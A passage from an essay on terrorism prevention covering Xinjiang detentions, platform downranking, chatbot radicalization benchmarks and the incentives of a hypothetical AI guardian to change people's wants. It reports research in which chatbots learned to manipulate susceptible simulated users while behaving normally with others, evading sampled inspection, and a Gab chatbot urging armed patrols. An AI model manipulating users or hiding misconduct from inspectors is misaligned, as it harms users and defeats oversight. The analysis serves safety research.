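Other leaked files record why officials detained particular people. The Karakax List, a spreadsheet from one county, covers 311 people in the centres. The reasons include having too many children, wearing a veil or a beard, being born in certain years, and applying for a passport without leaving the country. The BBC reported in 2020 that one man was listed for applying for a passport even though officials had noted that he posed "no practical risk".

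Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) examined a second list, of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the IJOP had apparently flagged. According to the South China Morning Post's *China’s big data policing platform ‘arbitrarily’ targets Uygurs in Xinjiang*, the reasons included lawful travel, age and family relationships.

OHCHR judged the Karakax List highly likely to be authentic. It could not verify all the leaked files and did not rely on any of them as the only source for a finding. Former detainees gave its interviewers similar reasons for their detention, such as having foreign contacts or downloading WhatsApp. Others said officials had told them only that there was a quota to fill.

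### How many people?

The Chinese government has not published the number of people it sent to the centres. It told the UN that it could not give one because people were always coming and going. The outside estimates vary widely, and several of them come from Adrian Zenz, a German researcher who works with Chinese government documents:

| Estimate | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | February 2018 | Human Rights Watch's early estimate |
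| About 890,000 | March 2018 | A leaked table of detainees, published by *Newsweek Japan* |
| Just over 1 million | May 2018 | Zenz's upper estimate, extrapolated from that table |
| Up to 1.8 million | November 2019 | Zenz's later estimate, from local government documents |
| 12.3–12.7 per cent of minority adults in one county | Published in 2022, for 2018 | Leaked police spreadsheets covering nearly the whole county |

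Research of this kind suggests that 10 to 20 per cent of minority adults in the places studied were in some form of detention in 2017 and 2018. Xinjiang has roughly 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. If 9 million of them were adults, the same rate across the region would mean 0.9 to 1.8 million people detained. But the true total could be lower, because the best local evidence comes from the south, where the campaign was probably harshest. The estimates also rely on overlapping sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Some count people in prisons as well as in the centres.

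OHCHR did not endorse any total, but concluded that the centres had held a "substantial proportion" of the Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim minorities. The government reported arresting 12,995 terrorists between 2014 and early 2019. If a million people passed through the centres, that is about 77 for every arrest, and more for every terrorist if some of those arrested were not terrorists.

### The UN's findings and China's reply

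OHCHR's assessment, published on 31 August 2022, drew on Chinese laws, official statistics, satellite images and interviews with 40 people with first-hand knowledge of Xinjiang. Of these, 26 had been detained or had worked in facilities there. None of those held in the centres had been free to leave. They described armed guards, constant hunger, compulsory patriotic songs and a ban on prayer. Two thirds of the former detainees described treatment that would amount to torture or other ill-treatment, including being beaten with electric batons while strapped to a chair.

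The office concluded that large-scale arbitrary detention had taken place at least from 2017 to 2019, that the allegations of torture were credible, and that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. It could not establish how widespread the torture was. The forty people who were able to speak to the UN were not a representative sample, but their accounts matched each other and much of the written evidence.

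China rejected all the accusations. In its formal reply, it said the assessment was based on "disinformation and lies fabricated by anti-China forces", according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 not to debate the report.

The two sides also disagree about whether people entered the centres voluntarily, but China's own laws are strong evidence that not everyone did. Under the 2018 rules, the police can send someone to a centre without a trial, and a prosecutor can offer a place there instead of a prison sentence.

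### After the centres

In December 2019 the head of the regional government announced that all the trainees had "graduated". OHCHR could not confirm this, and noted that the laws behind the centres remained in force. It also found signs that the authorities had shifted from re-education to imprisonment. In 2016, courts in Xinjiang gave 8,136 people sentences of more than five years, life imprisonment or death, or 27 per cent of everyone they sentenced. In 2017 they gave such sentences to 86,655 people, or 87 per cent. The figures do not show how many of these cases concerned terrorism or extremism.

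Those sentences still matter in 2026 because anyone who began a ten-year term in 2017 will be in prison until 2027 unless released early. Outsiders cannot check how many people this applies to. The government now emphasizes prosperity. *Xinjiang in its most prosperous period ever* (2025), a release from the state broadcaster CGTN, summarizes a September 2025 white paper in which the government says the region is in its best period of development ever and takes credit for strengthening "cultural identity".

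### Drift or pretext?

The official argument sets no limit on how far prevention can extend. If attackers act on extremist ideas, and those ideas spread through religious customs among people who don't speak Chinese and don't have jobs, then customs, language and employment all become security matters. The aim of dealing with terrorism at its source gives officials no basis for deciding that a wedding, for example, is too far removed from a bombing to be a security concern.

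The government accepted one limit in principle, freedom of religious belief, but officials could avoid it by classifying a belief or practice as extremism. C. S. Lewis had similarly feared that rulers would call unwelcome opinions a disease. International law protects freedom of thought absolutely, but no court in China would enforce that protection against the Party.

However, many observers doubt that prevention was the real aim. The Soufan Center, an American organization that studies security, regards the policy as a way for the Communist Party to consolidate its power. Human Rights Watch concluded from the app that gathering information about genuine terrorism was not a central goal of the IJOP. The 2017 regulation lists making religion "more Chinese" among its aims. If officials sought control and assimilation all along, Xinjiang is weak evidence that a sincere effort to prevent attacks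 gradually turns into an effort to control beliefs.

The number of people detained does not show whether the detentions were meant to prevent attacks, because an official who sincerely believed that ideas cause attacks, and could not tell who would act on them, might also re-educate everyone who seemed open to them. Detaining people for having too many children is much harder to explain as prevention.

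The best evidence about the government's motives comes from the Xinjiang Papers, more than 400 pages of internal documents that the *New York Times* described in 2019. In secret speeches in 2014, President Xi Jinping treated terrorism as a serious danger, so the fear of attacks was not invented for foreign audiences. He argued that economic growth would not be enough to stop terrorism, since violence in Xinjiang had risen along with living standards. He also wanted a struggle against extremist thought, but he rejected the view that the state should eradicate Islam.

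The papers also include a script for officials to use with students who came home and found their relatives gone. If students asked whether their relatives had committed a crime, officials were to say that they had not, but that unhealthy thoughts had "infected" them and would make them a threat if left uncorrected.

The leaders probably had both aims and saw little difference between them. The Party treats separatism, extremism and terrorism as one connected threat, so a strong Uyghur identity could look like an early stage of terrorism. Xinjiang is therefore only modest evidence that sincere prevention drifts beyond its original aim. It is much stronger evidence that the language of prevention does not restrain a government that wants to go further, because that holds whether or not the government was sincere.

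Some officials thought the campaign had gone too far. Wang Yongzhi ran Yarkand, a southern county where dozens of people had died in an attack and its aftermath in 2014. He built detention centres there, but he worried that mass detention would deepen resentment and hold back the economy, and he quietly released more than 7,000 people. The Party removed and imprisoned him. The papers include his confession, which he may have signed under pressure, and which officials read out across Xinjiang as a warning.

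## How online platforms and chatbots moved from removing content to steering people

Companies such as Meta, Google and OpenAI decide what billions of people see and, increasingly, what answers they get to their questions, though they cannot detain people for the apps on their phones, as officials in Xinjiang could. At first, platforms mostly deleted terrorist material. They then began to intervene earlier, by showing people less of the material that came close to breaking the rules and by directing some people who searched for extremist content to something else. Chatbots can go further because they reply directly to a person who has a grievance.

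### The limits of deleting

Deleting content is a form of means denial because it takes propaganda and instructions away from people who might use them. Twitter suspended more than 1.2 million accounts for promoting terrorism between August 2015 and the end of 2017. But copies are easy to make. In March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the next 24 hours, but others got through.

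Deletion can also push people elsewhere. After Reddit took action against two of its communities, The_Donald and Incels, many members moved to independent websites. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2021 that the new sites had fewer users and less activity than the Reddit communities, but that the people who followed The_Donald to its new site became more hostile. Those who moved may also have become harder to reach.

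The larger difficulty was that much of what worried the companies broke no rule. A video hinting that a minority is plotting against the country may not quite violate a ban on hate speech. The companies call such content "borderline". They could have widened the ban to include it, but chose to leave it up and make it harder to come across.

### How downranking works

*Downranking* means lowering a post's place in a feed or a list of recommendations without deleting it. In outline, it works like this:

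1. People rate a sample of posts or videos against written guidelines.
2. Engineers use the ratings to train a classifier, software that estimates how likely any new item is to be borderline.
3. The ranking system predicts how much each user will engage with an item, then reduces that score if the classifier considers the item borderline.

Suppose a cooking video has a predicted score of 100 for some viewer and a conspiracy video has 180. The classifier is 90 per cent sure that the second is borderline, and the system takes off up to 80 per cent of the score in proportion to that confidence. The conspiracy video falls to 180 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), or about 50, and the viewer gets the cooking video. (Real systems use many more signals.)

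Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave the main argument for reducing the reach of borderline content in November 2018. The company's research suggested that people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking the rules, wherever the rules are set. Stricter rules would therefore only shift the most popular material to just within the new limit. Showing people less of anything near the limit removes the reward for posting it. Facebook called its whole approach "remove, reduce, inform". It deleted content that broke the rules, ranked bad but permitted content lower, and added labels or context to help people judge the rest. It said that when a fact-checker rated a story false, the story's future views fell by more than 80 per cent on average.

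YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend borderline content and harmful misinformation less often, including videos promoting miracle cures or claiming that the Earth is flat. It expected this to affect less than 1 per cent of its videos. By December it reported that the time Americans spent watching such videos, when recommended from channels they did not subscribe to, had fallen by 70 per cent. In 2021 it said it aimed to keep borderline videos below 0.5 per cent of views from such recommendations, which on a site of YouTube's size could still be many millions of views.

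These figures come from the companies and use their own definitions of borderline. In an outside check, Marc Faddoul, Guillaume Chaslot and Hany Farid found a smaller change. They collected about 8 million YouTube recommendations over fifteen months and reported in 2020 that the share of conspiracy videos had fallen by about 40 per cent. The drop had been larger in the spring of 2019 and then partly reversed.

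YouTube's figure also leaves out subscribers. Annie Chen and colleagues tracked what about 1,200 Americans watched in 2020. YouTube's recommendations rarely led people to extremist channels unless they already followed similar ones. Most of the viewing on extremist channels came from a very small group with strong racial or gender resentment, who often arrived through subscriptions or links from other sites. Downranking may well protect people who would otherwise come across this material by accident, but it does much less to stop those who look for it, and that group is more likely to include a future attacker.

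### Reduction as moderation

Tarleton Gillespie, who studies social media at Microsoft Research, argued in his 2022 essay *Do Not Recommend?* that reducing a post's visibility is a form of content moderation and deserves the same scrutiny as removing it. Public debate had concentrated on deleted posts and suspended users, while platforms were using classifiers to decide which permitted posts were misleading, risky or offensive enough to show to fewer people.

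Every ranking puts some posts below others, so nobody has a right to a particular place in a feed. But a post that does badly because people find it dull differs from one whose reach a company has cut because it disapproves of the content. The two look the same to the person who posted, so users who suspect a hidden penalty, which they call "shadowbanning", usually cannot find out whether they are right.

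Even the company can lose track of how its system is ranking posts. In 2022 *The Verge* reported on an internal Facebook document describing a fault in the News Feed. For several months the system had failed to downrank posts it should have, including some from people who repeatedly spread misinformation, and views of this material had risen by as much as 30 per cent. Meta said the fault had no meaningful long-term effect on its figures. Outsiders would probably have noticed if Facebook had stopped deleting such posts for months.

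### What Meta, YouTube and X do now

In January 2025 Meta said it would scale back downranking by ending most of it and requiring more confidence before applying the rest. It also replaced its American fact-checking programme with notes written by users. It kept automatic scanning for illegal and severe violations, including terrorism, but would otherwise generally wait for someone to report a post before acting. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals might have been mistakes.

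YouTube kept its recommendation policy but relaxed some of its rules on removal. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that moderators could leave up a public-interest video if as much as half of it broke the rules, up from a quarter.

X, formerly Twitter, made reducing reach its main method for handling much hateful content. Elon Musk's slogan after buying the company was "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach". Since April 2023 X has put a visible label on some of the posts it restricts, which makes it more open about its restrictions than the other two. It reported that labelled posts reached 81 per cent fewer people. At first, users who thought their posts had been wrongly labelled could send feedback, but X did not promise to reply.

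Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts a post's visibility because the post is illegal or against its rules must generally tell the author why, and large platforms must offer a way to complain. In July 2024 a court in Amsterdam ruled for Danny Mekić, a researcher, because X had not properly explained why it restricted his account after he posted about the European Commission's advertising.

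### Answering a search with another message

Downranking changes what people come across, whereas the *Redirect Method* is for people who are already searching. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, developed it with the British company Moonshot and other partners, and first tested it against Islamic State. The team bought advertisements beside the results for search terms that suggested sympathy for the group. Anyone who clicked went to a playlist of existing videos, such as interviews with defectors, clerics arguing against the group and footage of life under its rule. The team avoided making new films because its audience would distrust anything that looked like government work.

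In the eight-week pilot, about 320,000 people watched more than half a million minutes of video, or roughly a minute and a half each. This shows that the advertisements reached people and that some of them were curious. But the viewers may have included journalists and students, who also search for Islamic State, and the pilot did not follow anyone afterwards to see whether they had changed their minds. Todd Helmus and Kurt Klein of RAND also relied on clicks and viewing times when they examined an American version in 2018, and they recommended that future studies measure attitudes.

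Facebook adopted a similar scheme in 2019, offering Americans who searched for white-supremacist terms a link to Life After Hate, a charity that helps people leave such groups. But when the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, searched Facebook for 226 white-supremacist organizations in 2022, the link appeared in only 14 per cent of cases.

A search company could run a much better test fairly cheaply by showing the link to a random half of the people who use the listed terms, then comparing the two groups' later searches over several months. Even a clear result would not show whether the link prevents attacks, because the test would measure only searches.

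### Counter-narratives and prebunking

The videos in the playlist are *counter-narratives*, messages that dispute the story extremists tell. A 2020 Campbell Collaboration review by Sarah Carthy and colleagues included 19 studies of such messages. The messages reduced some risk factors, such as hostility towards other groups, but had no clear effect on people's intention to act violently. Many of the experiments dealt with general prejudice and did not use terrorist propaganda, so they are only indirect evidence about attackers.

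Another 2020 paper, *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS? Yes, but Not for Their Target Audience*, by Jocelyn Bélanger and colleagues, had a more worrying result. Counter-narratives reduced support for ISIS among people in general but not among those at greatest risk. The pattern is the same as in the invented case of the persuasion programme, where the half of the would-be attackers who were won over were all weakly committed.

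*Prebunking* tries to act earlier. Much like a vaccine, it warns people about a manipulative technique and shows them a weakened example before they meet the real thing. In an experiment by Kurt Braddock with 357 people, those who were warned before reading extremist propaganda found the group behind it less credible and were less willing to support it. Stephan Lewandowsky and Muhsin Yesilada found a short video similarly effective in a 2021 study of 591 people. Nabil Saleh and colleagues later tested a game with 191 young people in parts of Iraq that Islamic State had once held. Those who played it became better at recognizing recruiters' tactics.

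The largest test took place on YouTube, though it concerned misinformation rather than extremism. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues reported that they had shown videos as advertisements and asked viewers a single question within a day. People who had seen a video were about 5 per cent better at identifying the technique it described. Other research suggests these effects fade without reminders.

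One clear advantage of prebunking over counter-narratives is that it can teach people to notice manipulation without telling them what to believe. But none of these trials counted attacks, so, like the evaluations of deradicalization programmes, they don't show whether the interventions prevent attacks.

### Chatbots and grievances

Unlike a video, a chatbot can respond to whatever a person has just said, for as long as they want to talk. Experiments show that chatbots can change political opinions, so their replies to an angry person matter more than a video playlist does.

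Most tests have concentrated on attack planning. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes one that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran with CNN in late 2025. Researchers posed as thirteen-year-old boys planning attacks and tested ten chatbots in 18 scenarios. Eight were willing to help. Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude usually refused, and only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of violence. A chatbot can therefore be fairly good at means denial (refusing to help) but do little motive shaping (dissuading the user).

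The *Elevate* benchmark, which the Christchurch Call Foundation presented in November 2026, tested how 11 chatbots affect a person whose wish to do harm is still forming. The foundation grew out of commitments that governments and technology companies made after the Christchurch mosque murders. Its adviser Mackenzie Rice told Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, that other researchers were already studying a later stage, testing whether AI could help someone carry out an attack.

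Windeler and Rice explain the method in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* The team uses published intelligence research to write opening messages like those a vulnerable person might send. A panel that includes people who work with former extremists checks whether the messages are realistic. A simulated user then talks with the chatbot for several turns, because safeguards can weaken and flattery can increase as a conversation goes on. Judges score the whole conversation. The team compares AI judges with human ones but relies on the experts to decide whether the scores are valid.

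There are two types of scenario. In "exploration", the user wants information, and the chatbot has to recognize when to decline or leave something out. In "expression", the user has a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid making it more extreme. At a minimum, the chatbot should never endorse an extremist idea or bring one up itself. This is less demanding than persuasion, since the chatbot can pass without changing anyone's mind.

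Judges often disagreed about these earlier conversations, and Jankowicz reports that a chatbot failed a scenario if a majority of them failed it. Rice said that people "don't agree on what exactly harm looks like" once a test moves away from attack planning. A majority vote is a reasonable way to get a score, but with five judges it treats a three-to-two decision the same as a unanimous one. If each judge independently had a 60 per cent chance of failing a certain reply, the majority would fail it 68 per cent of the time, and a company might then train its chatbot never to give that reply. Publishing the split for each conversation would show developers which failures reflect a consensus.

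The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, has run similar tests on chatbots. Its report *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) classifies replies by chatbot, ideology and stage of radicalization. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* gives two of the worst examples. Arya, a chatbot from the far-right network Gab, answered a user's fears about migrants and crime by advising him to arm his household and form a patrol of "trusted White men". Nomi, a companion chatbot, at first resisted a user's complaints about feminism, but after ten exchanges it agreed to stop defending feminism. That is far from endorsing violence, and many people who object to feminism do so peacefully. A test that counts this reply as a failure measures how a chatbot handles political opinions as well as danger.

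Both projects used researchers or simulated users, so they measured what chatbots write and not what happens to the people who read it.

### The Tumbler Ridge killings

A Canadian case has put pressure on AI companies to act earlier. In June 2025 OpenAI detected activity related to gun violence on a ChatGPT account and suspended the account, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's user killed their mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The user then killed five pupils and an education assistant at a nearby secondary school before killing themself. Another 27 people were injured.

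The Next Web (2026), drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and that some recommended telling Canadian police. OpenAI's leaders reportedly decided that the case did not meet the company's higher threshold for reporting. The user later had a second account, which OpenAI found only after police released the user's name. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

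Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in San Francisco that month, and pupils and staff filed another thirty in September. The government of British Columbia also sued, asking for its costs and for a court order to change how OpenAI handles violent conversations. According to the Korean lawyer 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, OpenAI accepts that it suspended the account and did not tell the police. The plaintiffs allege that this was negligent, and that ChatGPT was a defective product because it accepted and reinforced the user's violent thinking. No court has decided either allegation. It has also not been established how specific the conversations were, who made the decision, or whether a report would have prevented the killings.

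The first allegation concerns a late measure, calling the police, while the second concerns how the chatbot should have talked to the user months earlier, which a court would find much harder to define. 정 also notes an awkward incentive, since a company that looks for dangerous conversations may end up with more legal responsibility than one that never looks.

### Over 200 referrals in three months

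OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026, states that the company contacts the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. Staff review the most serious cases using structured criteria, with advice from mental-health and behavioural experts. After the killings, OpenAI promised Canada's government that it would give Canadian police a direct contact and do more to calm users.

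On 30 October OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It also announced measures that apply before a threat is imminent, described in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account if this happens repeatedly. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems even if they show no sign of violent intent. Everyone, whatever their age or reason for asking, will get less detail about past mass attacks.

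The last of these is a population strategy in Rose's sense. It inconveniences historians and novelists to hinder a few possible imitators, and researchers disagree about how common imitation is. The inconvenience to each person is small, though, because the limit covers attackers' methods and people can still ask about the victims or the warning signs.

The effect of the 200 referrals is unclear. OpenAI believes they are helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists only 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of the year, so the company seems to volunteer information about possible violence far more often than governments urgently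 ask for it.

Prevent received about 170 referrals per million people in England and Wales in a year. If ChatGPT had 500 million users, a low estimate, OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter would be fewer than 2 per million a year. Such a low rate is to be expected from a rule that requires an imminent threat. The threshold may fall, because the lawsuits give OpenAI much the same reason to over-report as teachers have under Prevent. More reports would also need more people to check them, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that already cannot keep up.

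In one case OpenAI cited, Rijo reports, a Brazilian farmer allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The man spent 54 days in custody before a court released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that investigators received only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, they could not tell whether the chatbot had calmed him down or encouraged him. The referral may still have saved the boy's life.

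OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it has not committed to publishing the number of referrals by country or the number of conversations that ChatGPT ends.

### Is steering gentler than banning?

The case for steering is that it forbids less than removal does. People can still find a downranked video if they look for it, and they can ignore a redirect link. If a platform could only delete or do nothing, it would have to ban a great deal of lawful speech or recommend it to everyone. Steering would therefore often pass the least restrictive means test. Mistakes also do less harm, because a wrongly downranked post keeps some of the readers it would lose if it were deleted.

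The case against is that people find it harder to see and therefore harder to challenge:

| Measure | What the user notices | What an appeal could change |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a post | The post has gone | The company can put it back |
| Downranking | Fewer views, often with no reason given | The company can restore its reach |
| Redirecting a search | An advertisement or a link | Little, but the user can ignore it |
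| Steering by a chatbot | An ordinary reply | Unclear, since there is no earlier version to restore |
| Referral to the police | Perhaps nothing until the police arrive | A court can review what the police do next |

Steering looks mild and attracts few complaints, so a company can apply it to far more people and opinions than it would dare to ban. A rule that halves the audience for a political view may affect public debate more than deleting a few hundred posts would.

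Telling authors that their posts have been downranked solves much of this problem. X's labels and the European right to an explanation show that platforms can do this. Downranking still works when authors know about it, because it mostly affects people who would never have searched for the post. Notice also helps spammers and propagandists learn what triggers a penalty, which is a reason to withhold some technical details but not to hide the penalty from everyone.

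Steering by chatbots is harder to detect and challenge. If a chatbot openly disagrees with an angry user and explains why, he can argue or leave, much as he could with an honest mentor. If its developers have trained it to change the subject, stress certain facts or weaken his interest in a cause without saying so, he cannot tell this from an ordinary answer, because neither he nor anyone he complains to can see the reply he would otherwise have received. Developers could publish the instructions that govern such conversations and let outside researchers compare replies with and without them. This would not give individual users an appeal, but it would let the public see in which direction and how strongly a chatbot pushes people.

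## Whether an AI guardian could be kept from changing minds

A company can choose whether to train its chatbot to steer angry users, but a guardian AI's task would itself create pressure to steer people, because changing what people want is one way to prevent attacks. Two writers described such systems years before anyone could have built one. Neither asked for a machine that reforms people or completely ruled one out.

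### The Sysop and the AI Nanny

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) described a hypothetical "Sysop", a superintelligent AI that would act as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. People could do as they liked with their own share of matter, but a man who tried to turn his into a laser aimed at your house would get an "illegal operation" error. The Sysop would also refuse requests to kill someone or to upgrade a person's mind against their will.

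This is almost pure means denial. Yudkowsky thought the Sysop would have to block attacks however well people lived, because a single aggressor is enough to start a war. He complained that Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* never explains why everyone becomes peaceful once they are free, immortal and rich.

Yudkowsky also saw that an AI told to satisfy people as much as possible might simply alter their brains, and he wanted a rule about consent to prevent this. The rule would stop the AI from rewiring someone by force, but it is less clear whether it would stop the AI from talking that person into agreeing. Yudkowsky did not want programmers to fix the Sysop's role in advance. The AI would adopt that role only if it predicted good results, so whether it limited itself to blocking violations would depend on its own judgement.

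*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposed a less intelligent system with more duties. The AI Nanny would be somewhat smarter than people, have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. It would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel found the idea odious but thought it might be better than the alternatives, because technology lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage.

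None of the Nanny's listed goals mentions motives. One is to prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its other goals, which is means denial. Another is to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, which would be good in itself and would also change what people want, much as summer jobs seem to have done in Chicago. A reader who commented on the essay argued that nobody blows things up when they have everything they need. The same reader mentioned a grimmer option, wiring people's heads for permanent ecstasy.

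The closest thing to a limit is a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. That would probably protect the whole population from secret drugging. It would give much less protection to a small group that the majority fears, and an AI that could shift public opinion could also change what the majority opposes.

### Wants as one more variable

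Suppose the invented country builds a guardian AI and scores it on how few attacks succeed. Its actions can affect the score by several routes:

- licences → access to materials → attacks → score
- guards → chance of success → attacks → score
- messages → what people want → number of attempts → attacks → score

An AI guardian could raise its score by changing what people want, even if its goal doesn't mention beliefs. Tom Everitt and colleagues stated the general rule in 2021 that a system can have an incentive to control something if its decision affects that thing, which in turn affects its score. Whether the system acts on the incentive depends on how difficult that would be and on its other instructions. In the invented country, each would-be bomber accounts for 0.02 successful attacks a year (0.1 × 0.2), so changing the minds of 50 of them raises the score as much as stopping one bomb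 that would have gone off.

In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users, and the chatbots learned to manipulate those users. When only 2 per cent of the users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots learned to pick them out and behave normally with the rest. An inspector who sampled a few hundred of these conversations at random would have seen mostly good behaviour. Real people may be harder to read than simulated ones.

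### How well AI persuades people now

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy, had a text conversation of about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Some talked to an AI and others to one of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had helped choose the issues and been paid to research them. They moved people about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved people about 13. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

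The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human typing speed, it did no better than coached debaters. Its persuasiveness depended on how many factual claims it made, whether or not they were true, and people were poor at telling which were false. The effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later.

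Hidden persuasion has so far changed minds much less than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The comparison is not quite fair to the hidden method, because the chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up and may have had few chances to argue.

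Conspiracy beliefs are closer to the beliefs that matter here. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had about 2,200 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that argued against it. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. *Just the Facts* (2026) repeated the treatment in several versions. Belief fell by 11.6 points when the AI offered relevant facts and counterarguments without instructions to persuade, and by 9.1 points when the researchers told people beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them. Neither change made the treatment detectably weaker, though the warning could have reduced the effect by as much as 6 points.

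Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI could substantially raise unsure people's belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Telling the AI to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead.

These results weaken the case for secrecy. If an open conversation works about as well as a disguised one, designers could currently require openness with little loss of effectiveness.

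### What this implies for committed attackers

None of these experiments tested people who were planning to kill anyone. The participants had volunteered for surveys, and most had no strong reason to resist. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) says a few conversations would be unlikely to change a firmly held view. A man about to bomb a concert hall may also refuse to talk, or pretend to agree, as Ali Harbi Ali did with his mentor.

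Changing someone's opinion is also different from changing their behaviour, but AI can affect both. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as professional fundraisers did. But when Hackenburg and colleagues offered people another chance to donate about four and a half months later, the effect had disappeared. If an attacker's change of heart faded like that, the guardian would have to keep talking to him.

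None of this is nearly enough against a weapon that a single person could use to cause a catastrophe. Halving the risk from an apocalyptic residual of 8,000 people would require changing the minds of about 99 per cent of them. The best figure above is 48 per cent, and it comes from ordinary people discussing public policy.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further, arguing that the laboratory results have not carried over to the real world. Every campaign and intelligence agency can already use these systems, yet Tadepalli finds no evidence that the systems are changing minds on a large scale. This is a fair point, although the most successful covert campaign would be the hardest to notice.

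But a guardian would have an incentive to use even weak persuasion if it took few resources. If the 1-point effect somehow carried over to the wish to attack, it would remove 10 of the country's 1,000 would-be bombers and prevent one attack every five years. A system that already ran everyone's chatbot could do this with almost no extra resources. It might also have methods that no experiment has tested, such as choosing a person's news, job offers and acquaintances for years.

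### Writing the limit into the score

Designers could try to remove a guardian's incentive to change people's minds. In 2022 Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed *path-specific objectives*. Designers mark part of the world as "delicate", meaning that the system should not use it as a means to an end, and train the system only on the effects of its actions that do not run through that part. For a guardian, the delicate part would be people's wants. Designers would calculate the score as if those wants had stayed as they would have been under some default behaviour, so changing someone's mind would not raise the score.

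Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, suggested a stopgap in 2024 that would penalize an AI for changing people's values. The penalty would be based on the difference between those values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing.

Suppose the guardian in the invented country is choosing among four measures. It starts from 1,000 would-be bombers and 20 expected attacks.

- A licence for a chemical cuts the chance of getting the means from 0.1 to 0.06.
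- Heavy policing halves the chance of success but angers another 250 people into wanting to attack.
- Secret messages halve the number of would-be bombers.
- An announcement corrects a false rumour that the owners of the concert hall paid for a massacre, and 300 people give up the idea of attacking.

The penalty in this example is 0.02 attacks for each person whose wants change, which is what each would-be bomber contributes to the total.

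| Measure | Would-be bombers afterwards | Attacks actually prevented | Path-specific score | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | 1,000 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Heavy policing | 1,250 | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Secret messages | 500 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Correcting the rumour | 700 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A guardian scored only on attacks would send the secret messages. Under the path-specific objective, it has no reason to send them. But it now prefers heavy policing to the licence, even though policing prevents fewer attacks, because the score leaves out every effect on people's wants, including the resentment that policing causes. The method removes the incentive to change people's wants deliberately, so it works best when those wants are unlikely to change much by accident.

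The penalty leads to the licence, which seems the best of the four choices for anyone who objects to secret messages. But it treats an honest correction the same as a secret campaign. Harms accepts this as a real drawback, and admits that his rule would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. The rule could also backfire. If creating jobs made people more contented, the guardian could reduce its penalty by making them discontented again.

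Another approach is to make the AI indifferent to what people conclude. It would give them relevant information, but would not select it to change what they want. The guardian could then correct the rumour because it was false and somebody had asked, not because it expected fewer bombings as a result. Testers could check this by giving a copy of the system false forecasts of an announcement's effects. If the system were indifferent, it would make the same announcement whether the forecast predicted fewer bombings or more.

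### Can anyone separate counsel from manipulation?

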